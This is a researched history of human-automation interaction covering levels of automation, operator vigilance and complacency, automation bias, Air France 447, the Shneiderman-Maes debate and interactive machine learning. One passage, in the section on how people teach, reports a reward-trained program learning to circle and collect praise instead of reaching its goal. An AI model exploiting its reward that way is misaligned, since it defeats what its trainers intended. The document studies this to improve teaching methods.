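Suppose a sensor detects a leak in an undersea pipe. At level 4 the computer recommends closing a particular valve, and at level 5 it closes the valve if the operator agrees. At level 6 it closes the valve after thirty seconds unless she objects, and at level 7 it closes the valve and then informs her. Moving from level 5 to level 6 puts her on the loop instead of in it, because her silence now lets the action go ahead. A person over the loop has no obvious place on the scale, because the scale describes single decisions, not who set the limits for them.

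*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied levels of automation separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank, for example, could collect documents and calculate a score automatically, leave the decision to a loan officer, and pay out automatically once she signs. Designers were to choose a level for each stage by considering its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skills. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

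### The dispute over levels

One objection is that a level describes what the person and the computer each do, but not what each needs from the other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, makes this interdependence the central concern of design. In SUPERMAN, the computer turned the nut, but it depended on the operator to place the hand properly, and she depended on the screen to see which step it had reached. Removing that display could make the work much harder without changing the level. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman later objected to the single scale as well and proposed two dimensions instead.

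Jamieson and Skraaning add a practical objection. Several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation in rigid levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked from lowest to highest. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

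They also question whether levels of automation predict performance. Only four of the 18 experiments pooled in a well-known review used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear operators to these four. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of the five studies and worse in another, while the other three showed no consistent relation. Small studies can miss real effects, so this is weak evidence that levels make no difference, but it is a good reason not to base the design of a control room on results from students.

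David Kaber defends levels of automation as handy and as the best guidance available until somebody offers a replacement. He also points out that SAE, the engineering body, adopted a set of levels for automated driving. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he acknowledges several criticisms, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to his paper, argue that a poor predictor isn't handy and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it. They are persuasive about prediction, but the scale is still an easy way to describe whether a machine waits for approval or only allows a veto.

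### What nobody knew in 1984

Sheridan and Hennessy's report came out of a US National Research Council workshop of nine experts in February 1983. Government and industry were adopting supervisory control, but the experts admitted that they knew little about the strategies supervisors use, how best to divide work between people and computers, or how errors arise between the two.

No existing model described the supervisor's work as a whole. Researchers could model practised skills and rule-following, but not how people reason through unfamiliar situations, where a supervisor matters most. Evidence about real emergencies was also scarce and slow to gather. In one study of nuclear plant failures, investigators spent nearly 120 hours reconstructing the decisions in each event and had access to only four major events.

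The experts asked how supervisors could keep the skills they would need when the automation failed, and what would make their trust in a system appropriate. They also asked how a person teaching a machine a new task could know what it already understood. SUPERMAN's operator could find out by reading the list of commands on her screen, most of which she had entered herself, but an intelligent system that filled in steps itself would give her no such list.

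## What monitoring does to the person who monitors, 1950–2014

When engineers automate a process, they often leave a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that only someone who is already controlling the process can do this job well. Her short paper appeared in an engineering journal and used examples from process plants and cockpits. By late 2016, some 1,800 scholarly works had cited it (Strauch, 2017).

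### Bainbridge's four premises

Her argument starts with skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

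Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and a classroom course can't replace that. Bainbridge passed on a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

The second premise concerns the operator's knowledge of the current state of the process. An operator keeps in mind predictions and half-made decisions about the process, and these take time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from a computer in a hurry hasn't had that time, so she acts on very little information.

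Bainbridge's third premise is that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Finally, Bainbridge called monitoring a computer that makes decisions "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if engineers installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what she should base her judgement on.

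The fourth premise is too strong if it covers every kind of check. A pilot can see that the aircraft is heading for a hill even if he or she couldn't calculate a better descent than the computer. The premise holds where the only way to know whether a decision is right is to make it again. The other three premises are claims about human performance, which experiments can test. The evidence for the half-hour limit was already more than thirty years old.

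### Half an hour at the clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he built a laboratory task that imitated the sweep of a radar screen. A pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes. The volunteers had to report each double jump, and some watched for two hours.

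Participants missed more jumps after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. A 30-minute break restored it completely. Warning them beforehand to expect more signals during a coming danger period made no difference. A telephone message after an hour, urging them to try harder, sharply improved their performance, though the interruption may have helped as much as the encouragement.

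The size of the decline matters for Bainbridge's premise. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 vigilance studies and found that the loss was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was small when the signal was stationary, and he thought the larger losses with moving signals came partly from tired eyes. He acknowledged that his data were poor because almost all the studies omitted important details of their conditions.

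People can therefore keep watch for longer than half an hour, but they do it less well, perhaps not well enough for a control room. Mackworth's volunteers had a signal to report every 100 seconds on average, whereas a serious fault in a plant might occur once in several years, and people detect fewer signals when signals are rarer. Experiments with more complicated displays also leave it unclear whether people can monitor a plant well enough. In some, with 6 to 36 sources to watch, performance hardly declined over several hours, but the observers missed many signals throughout.

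Researchers also disagree about what declines. Since the early 1960s many of them have used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a signal from other events from how willing she is to report one. The measure of the first is sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a monitor at first reports 84% of the signals and wrongly reports 2.3% of the other events. Her sensitivity is 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later she reports 69% of the signals and 0.6% of the other events, so her sensitivity is 0.5 − (−2.5), which is still 3. She can tell signals from other events as well as before, but she has become more cautious about reporting them. If her false alarms had stayed at 2.3%, her sensitivity would have fallen to 2.5.

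The National Academies' review concluded that the decline often reflects caution, and that true losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, raises a third possibility, that people simply stop looking for a while. They then report neither signals nor false alarms, which looks in the data like caution combined with lower sensitivity. The remedy depends on the cause. A cautious monitor may report more if her employer tells her that false alarms do little harm, but someone who has looked away needs a sound to draw her attention back.

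### Trusting a machine that usually works

Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to rely on. Complacency involves "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", according to a definition quoted by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation. Aviation experts blamed complacency for accidents before anyone had measured it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) made the first measurement in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially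 worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine missed.

In a second experiment, people only had to monitor. They caught the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. The complacent participants in the first experiment could therefore have seen the failures, but they were giving their attention to the steering and the fuel. That can be a sensible choice, since checking a reliable routine takes time from work that nobody else is doing. It becomes a mistake when a missed failure does much more harm than slightly worse steering.

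This result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, but the sessions were short and the failures were frequent enough to measure within them. A person with a single task and regular failures to catch is much better placed to notice them than an operator on a quiet night shift. Designers can't reproduce those conditions by making the machine fail more often, an idea Bainbridge had already rejected because operators would stop trusting the machine.

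### Taking over after a failure

After noticing a failure, a person must still take over the task. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when people resume a task that a computer has been doing. Participants made navigation decisions for simulated car journeys with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The program's role ranged from none, through giving advice, to making the whole decision. Then it failed, and the participants had to decide by themselves.

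People who had handed over the whole decision took longer to decide just after the failure. They had noticed the facts of the situation about as well as people who had worked by hand, but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively looking at one. Their result supports Bainbridge's second premise and suggests that showing an operator all the data wouldn't be enough to keep them ready.

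This combination of lost skill and lost awareness is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked for a way to divide work between people and automation that would avoid it. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, and the study tested ten levels of automation. During some trials, the automation handed full control back to the student three times, for a minute each time.

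While everything worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and chose the targets themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped with the planning. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also based on 30 people and staged failures, found that automating the execution helped most in normal operation, but people who no longer carried out the actions recovered less well when the automation failed.

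Older experiments support this. Strauch describes one by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored it under automatic control.

### Errors of omission and commission

A computer that gives advice can mislead an operator by failing to report an event or by giving wrong advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error with students in a simulated flight task. Half the students had an automated aid that reported events and recommended responses, and the other half had only the gauges. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

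Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that the gauges showed but the aid failed to announce, an error of omission. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, an error of commission. Automation bias includes both kinds of error. In both cases the correct information was on the screen, so supplying it wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

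*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such studies, concludes that both experts and novices show automation bias, as do both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. This suggests that the errors weren't just carelessness by students with nothing at stake. The review also concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues did reduce the errors by telling students they would have to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Research on how people handle advice from AI systems is a separate and larger field.

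### What more automation costs

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments to see whether more automation brings both benefits and losses. They measured automation by how much the machine did at each stage of a task and how late a stage it reached, so a program that gathers data counts as less automation than one that chooses what to do.

With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people performed worse and were less aware of the situation. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that designers have to trade the gains off against the losses. The losses were most likely to appear when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. At a bank, this is the difference between a program that flags a mismatch between a payslip and a bank statement and one that recommends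 refusing the loan.

Jamieson and Skraaning criticised this review because most of the participants were students. It also summarised results by whether they were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their size. The boundary is a reasonable starting point for a design, but the review doesn't establish that it holds in every control room.

### Remedies and their conditions

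Bainbridge didn't propose going back to manual control. She proposed several remedies, each with a condition attached.

| Remedy | Condition |
|---|---|
| Shut the process down automatically | Stopping is simple and cheap, unlike stopping an aircraft in the air |
| Let the operator work out what is wrong and shut down by hand | The process can run for several minutes without intervention |
| Drill the operator in fixed responses that buy time | She practises often on a realistic simulator, and the drills cover every category of failure |
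| Make the response automatic | Needed for failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it costs |
| Add alarms, and alarms on the alarms | There are few enough of them to help and not confuse |
| Have the operator check the computer's decisions in detail | The computer uses methods and a pace she can follow, even if others would be more efficient |
| Give her manual control for a short time in every shift | If this isn't practical, she practises on a simulator |

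Bainbridge saw no useful role for a person in responding to the fastest failures. She wrote that engineers shouldn't build a process if they can't provide a reliable automatic response to such failures and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Writers discussing the Fitts list had counted people's tendency to get worse gradually, rather than fail all at once, as an advantage, but gradual decline in a machine makes failure harder to notice. Automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open, and then the level falls without warning. She proposed having the automatic system check for unusual movements of its own, such as a valve that keeps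 opening.

Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give operators the least practice.

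### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the plane was at 35,000 feet. The readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting.

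The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and it came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

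Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They also had only seconds to work out the state of the aircraft, while their instruments disagreed. Bainbridge described both difficulties in her paper. The accident also shows that her advice about obvious failure needs an addition, because a crew must also know what has failed and what still works. The autopilot's disconnection was obvious, but its cause wasn't, and the warning that followed was misleading.

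The BEA also examined earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and found that the crews had kept control. A sudden handover is dangerous, but the person who receives it can sometimes manage it.

### The case for automation

Flying became much safer while cockpits became more automated. Boeing's yearly accident statistics show several fatal accidents per million departures for commercial jets in the early 1960s and well under one by 2014. Automation can't account for all of this improvement, because engines, radar, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training improved too. But a fall of this size would be very hard to explain if the losses described above outweighed the gains.

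Some of the experiments Bainbridge cited also favour automation. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when controlling one simple thing, but better with an autopilot in the more complicated setting of a cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning more when the autopilot was on, presumably because it left them free to think.

Automation can help overall and still leave people with a badly designed job. Suppose crews flying by hand make 20 dangerous errors in 100,000 flights. An autopilot reduces these to 2, but it fails on 10 flights, and the crews, who are out of practice, mishandle 4 of them, for a total of 6. If regular practice cut the mishandled failures from 4 to 1, the total would fall to 3. If the autopilot instead failed on 100 flights and crews mishandled the same proportion, the total would be 42, and the airline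 would be better off without the autopilot.

The laboratory findings therefore bear mainly on the second step, in which designers decide what to leave for the person to do and how to prepare her for it. They support giving her practice, a part in the decision and a clear account of what has failed. They do not by themselves justify removing the autopilot, because that also depends on how often it fails and how well people do without it.

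In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that researchers in this field have treated people as unreliable components since Fitts, and have tried to reduce variation in how people work through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, that variation keeps most systems running, because no designer foresees everything. Their example is a new monitoring system for heart surgery. It didn't suit the way anaesthetic teams worked, so before each operation the teams went through an elaborate set-up of their own, assigning channels and rearranging the screen until they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

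Examples like this show a gap in the experiments, which count the failures people miss after a researcher has arranged for the machine to go wrong, but give participants no credit for rearranging the screen beforehand. The examples don't measure how often improvisation helps or does harm.

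## From operators to users: the turn to human-computer interaction, 1960–2020

As computers reached people who might have no training, researchers worried less about preventing operators' mistakes and more about what a person and a computer could achieve together. An employer could train a control-room operator for one plant and retrain her when the equipment changed, but someone who bought a word processor might get no training and could give up on it after ten minutes. Researchers also began to study the interface, meaning the screens, controls and feedback through which people and computers communicate. The field became known as human-computer interaction.

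### Licklider times his own thinking

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described the new aim two months before *Science* published Wiener's warning. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other. He contrasted this with "humanly extended machines", in which engineers had tried to automate everything and left people to do what they could not automate. The operators Bainbridge described 23 years later worked in systems of that kind.

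In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider had tried to record how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he chose what to work on largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

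If a computer had instantly done all the preparation, which took 85% of his time, he could have worked almost seven times as fast. If it had halved the preparation, he would have worked about 1.7 times as fast. The 85% figure comes from one man observing himself, and he soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records. The figure also includes time spent plotting graphs, although someone who plots by hand may notice things while doing it.

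Computers in 1960 solved problems that somebody had fully specified in advance. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets a sheet of paper 20 feet long, by which time the battle is over. Licklider wanted computers that were not only faster but also usable while people were still working out what the question was. People would set goals, propose hypotheses, judge results and deal with very unlikely events, while the computer searched, calculated and plotted in between. This division resembles the Fitts list, but here people and computers would take turns within a single line of thought.

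Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking one day. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. His case for involving people therefore depended on what machines couldn't yet do. An argument from responsibility, which became prominent in the 1990s, still applies as machines become more capable.

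### Shneiderman against Maes

In 1982 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at visible objects instead of typing commands. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and the screen responds within a tenth of a second. Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, built software agents, programs that learn people's habits and act on their behalf while they do something else. Shneiderman and Maes debated at two conferences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

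Shneiderman showed a display that plotted the ages of 4,700 young offenders against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took much longer. The display also showed odd yellow lines, which his team first took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found a group of drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people notice at a glance.

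His main concern was responsibility. He thought people are willing to answer for the result when they understand the display, feel in control and can predict what the system will do. He believed that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents leads people to blame the computer when a programmer or operator is at fault. His argument about the yellow lines has held up less well than this one, because a program can search for unusual clusters even if nobody foresaw a drug raid.

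Maes argued that some tasks aren't worth a person's attention however good the interface is. She said she wouldn't repair her own car even with a perfect interface. The web was too disorderly and changeable to fit on a display, and its new users had little training and more and more to keep track of. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let people tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD. The seller might ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and have the agent lower the price only near the end of two months. The seller was over the loop, setting the limits and leaving the bargaining to the agent.

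Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand, control and bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and accepted adaptation below the surface, as when an engine adjusts its fuel mixture while the pedal keeps working as the driver expects. Maes attributed much of their disagreement to the people they studied. Shneiderman's were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers used the web for a couple of hours a week.

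An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, where people make mistakes and have little time. Maes replied that she had deliberately worked on problems where errors, such as an unwanted web page, do little harm. Shneiderman pointed to Sheridan's work on supervisory control and said that operators who can't predict an automatic system tend to switch it off, even when it could help. He wanted simple systems and thorough rehearsal, because he thought people can't solve problems in an emergency. Bainbridge had wanted training in general problem-solving as well.

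The argument about responsibility remained unsettled. Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, quotes a 1995 interview in which Maes predicted that people would ask who is responsible when an agent buys something its owner doesn't want. In the debate, Maes said that people should take responsibility for their agents, as for any other software. According to UIST, a conference on interface software that brought the two debaters back together in 2026, neither side won. Direct manipulation remained the basis of graphical interfaces, while agents spread under other names, such as recommender systems.

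### When should a program ask?

An agent that acts for people has to guess what they want. Clippy, Microsoft's animated paperclip, became notorious for guessing badly, and *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) lists it among the overzealous designs that frustrated users by raising expectations that the underlying AI could not meet. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, proposed a way to decide when a program should step in. Either the person or the program can take the next step, and the program weighs the harm of a wrong guess before acting.

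His test program, LookOut, examined each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The choice depends on how much each outcome is worth to her. Suppose the values are these:

| LookOut's choice | She wants the appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
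| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that she wants it, the expected value of each choice is:

- Act: p
- Ask: 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p
- Do nothing: 0.2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when p is 0.4, and asking and acting are equally good when p is 0.75. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.75, and act above 0.75.

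The thresholds depend on the situation. If she is in a hurry, missing a wanted appointment is worse for her, so the program should step in at a lower probability. An unwanted calendar window gets in the way less on a large screen, so the program can also act at a lower probability there. For a payment, an unwanted action might be worth −9 instead of 0, and the program should act without asking only when the probability is above about 0.98. Annoyance with questions can have the opposite effect. If the value of an unneeded question falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in the table, asking is never the best choice, and the program should act by itself when the probability is above about 0.56.

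The rule also works only if the probabilities are accurate. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If only one in ten of a user's messages is relevant, a probability of 0.75 learned from the balanced sample corresponds to a true probability of 0.25, at which the program should do nothing. LookOut could improve with use, because it kept recording whether people opened their calendars after reading a message.

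Horvitz also tried to reduce the trouble caused by wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. He found that people spent more time on longer messages before they wanted help, so the program waited longer before offering it. He did not report testing whether these features saved people time.

### Teaching a program by painting

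Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen at Brigham Young University built Crayons, a tool that people taught deliberately, whereas LookOut learned mostly from people's actions as they did other work. Crayons was for interface designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser spot but knew nothing about image processing. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) calls the method "paint, view, correct", and it became a standard example of interactive machine learning.

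In one example, the designer creates two crayons, "skin" and "background", and paints a few strokes of each on a photograph of a hand. The program then classifies every pixel and shows the result over the photograph in transparent colour. At first it labels much of the hand as background. The designer paints more skin there, and the program gets most of the hand right but now labels some of the background as skin. Another round of painting corrects that.

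Interactive training works only if the program learns almost at once. Fails and Olsen wanted theirs to learn from 200,000 painted pixels, with 150 measurements of each, in under three seconds. They used a decision tree, which sorts pixels by a series of questions, such as whether the red value is above some threshold. Finding the best threshold for every question took too long, so the program considered only the middle fifth of the values. This made the trees somewhat worse, but people could correct them so quickly that they reached a good classifier sooner.

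Five briefly trained people tried four tasks, stopping when the program's output matched a careful hand-labelling on 98% of pixels. They averaged 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin and 39 seconds for a laser spot, and nobody needed more than seven minutes for any task. People who painted a little before checking the result tended to finish sooner than those who painted a lot first.

Fails and Olsen compared these times with the days, weeks or months that programming by hand could take, but they didn't measure programmers on the same tasks. The 98% target is also easy to meet for small objects. A laser spot usually covers much less than 2% of an image, so a program that labelled everything as background would pass. And because the score came from the images people had trained on, it measures how fast people could make the program match their intentions, not how well it would do on new images. Fails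 and Olsen answered that a designer who finds a new failure can add the image and paint a correction.

Correcting a program can take more time than it saves, though. Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman (2020), in *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback*, describe a program that traces shorelines a few points at a time while an analyst drags any misplaced points into position. After three images in which a lake had much the same outline, the program failed on a fourth in which the water had receded. They note that when eight out of ten points are wrong, the analyst would be quicker tracing the lake by hand.

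### How people really teach

A user who paints corrections gives roughly the kind of input the algorithm is designed for, but many people who teach learning programs don't. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak, Knox and Kulesza, 2014) brings together studies of how people teach these programs.

In several studies, people trained a program by giving it rewards, and they praised it more than they criticised it. This can teach the program the opposite of what they want. Suppose a user is teaching a simulated frog to reach a pond, and the lesson ends when it gets there. Walking straight to the pond takes four steps and earns four points. Wandering in a circle also takes four steps, of which she praises three and criticises one, so the frog earns two points. After three circles it has six points and can keep earning more, so a frog that maximises its total reward learns to stay out of the pond.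 Knox and Stone confirmed that many such programs avoided the goal. A common fix had been to make the program consider only immediate reward, but they later found a way to let it consider future rewards too.

People also use praise to give instructions. Thomaz and Breazeal had people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding its past actions, and told them they couldn't direct its next one. Some still praised an empty bowl because they wanted the robot to pick it up. The algorithm applied all feedback to past actions, so this praise would teach the robot the wrong thing. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the program to accept guidance as well, the robot learned significantly better.

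Active learning assumes that the teacher will keep answering the program's questions. Cakmak and her colleagues found that a robot's constant questions annoyed people, and some lost track of what they were teaching. A robot that asked only some of the time learned just as fast, and people liked it more. They preferred the version that waited until they invited questions. These findings support considering the burden of a question when deciding whether to ask it, as Horvitz had done.

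Many people want to give more than labels. When Stumpf and her colleagues showed people an email classifier's mistakes on paper and let them respond freely, the participants suggested new features for it to consider and said which features should count for more. But richer control is harder to use. In another study, people could see and adjust how strongly a classifier linked a word such as "job" with a topic. Most made the classifier significantly more accurate, but all ran into difficulties. They had thousands of words to choose from, and adjusting one word's link to a topic could affect seemingly unrelated messages.

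Rosenthal and Dey found that some explanations helped people label data, and that labels were most accurate when people saw the context and the program's guess but not how uncertain the program was. Showing the guess is useful if it is usually right. But automation bias could lead a labeller to confirm a wrong guess, and the program would then learn its own mistake.

Training a system can also change the person who trains it. A professional cellist training a program to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. Some students who built instruments with the same software changed their goals to suit what it could learn, which is reasonable in a musical experiment but would be worrying in medical diagnosis. Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to persuade other researchers to study users, and had run several of the studies themselves, so the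 cases don't show how common each behaviour is.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman had earlier partly conceded a point to Maes, and he went further in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that the familiar ten levels of automation had misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control, a view he admitted his own textbook had repeated. He put automation and human control on separate axes and urged designers to aim for high levels of both.

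One of Shneiderman's examples is a phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to focus somewhere else. During the debate with Maes, somebody had borrowed his autofocus camera, and almost all the photographs were useless because it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera. He also blamed the photographer, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no proper feedback. The phone camera automates more than the autofocus camera did and is also easier to correct.

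Shneiderman's hospital example is a device for giving pain medicine. A simple drip gives a fixed dose, and a fully automatic machine could adjust the dose using sensors, but sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger lets the patient ask for more. The device then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and limits the total over a few hours. Shneiderman would add software that adapts the dose to the patient, explanations for the patient, and a control centre that monitors hundreds of devices.

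He made exceptions for tasks that call for full automation or full human control. An airbag has to act before anybody can intervene, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also warned that too much of either is dangerous. Boeing left an automatic system on the 737 MAX out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. To guard against too much human control, aircraft prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers the ground.

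In an elevator, automation and human control increase together only if control means getting the result one wants, rather than directing how it happens. The passenger chooses the floor, and the machine handles the speed, the stops and the doors. She has about as much control as when an operator drove the elevator, but the operator's control has gone to the machine.

The camera shows that the combination is possible. It is harder to show that good design can achieve it in complicated, poorly understood tasks, which Shneiderman places at the frontier of research. He admits that researchers have yet to develop objective measures of control, and that loss of skill and vigilance remain difficult problems. Without objective measures, the claim about design is hard to refute, because one can always say that a failed system had too much automation.

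The evidence so far is mixed. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), people working with a robot felt more in charge of their actions with some automation than with full manual control, though this doesn't show that they could have stopped a mistake. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), which compared two software assistants, most users wanted to keep control of complex tasks and automate only the trivial steps. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) cites evidence that high automation is associated with complacency. Onnasch's pooled experiments point the same way, but they compared amounts of automation and didn't test whether a better interface could prevent the losses.

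A direct test would give two groups the same highly automated system. One group would use an ordinary interface, and the other would use one that follows Shneiderman's principles, including a visible state, informative feedback and reversible actions. Researchers would then make the automation fail. Shneiderman's claim would be weakened if the second group felt more in control but corrected no more of the failures, or corrected more only by taking most of the work back from the machine.

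## People as labellers, demonstrators and safety stops for learning programs, 1994–2017

Crayons could learn from a few minutes of painting, but many learning programs need thousands of examples or millions of attempts, and the people who could teach them have limited time. Between 1994 and 2017, researchers looked for ways to make better use of that time. They had people label the examples a program was least certain about, correct a program that was imitating them, approve or disapprove of a program's actions, and block dangerous ones.

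### Labelling the doubtful cases

Suppose an archive wants a program to find news stories about bonds, and only one story in a thousand is about them. If a librarian labels 500 randomly chosen stories, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is about bonds, which would leave the program with no example of a bond story to learn from.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, let the program pick the stories instead. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and called their method uncertainty sampling. It became a standard form of active learning:

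1. Train a first classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on a few examples.
2. Use it to estimate the probability that each unlabelled story belongs to the category.
3. Ask a person to label the few stories whose probabilities are closest to 0.5.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels so far, and return to step 2.

If the classifier gives a story a probability of 0.99, a label will usually just confirm the prediction. The classifier learns more from a label on a story with a probability of 0.5, where its prediction is no better than a guess.

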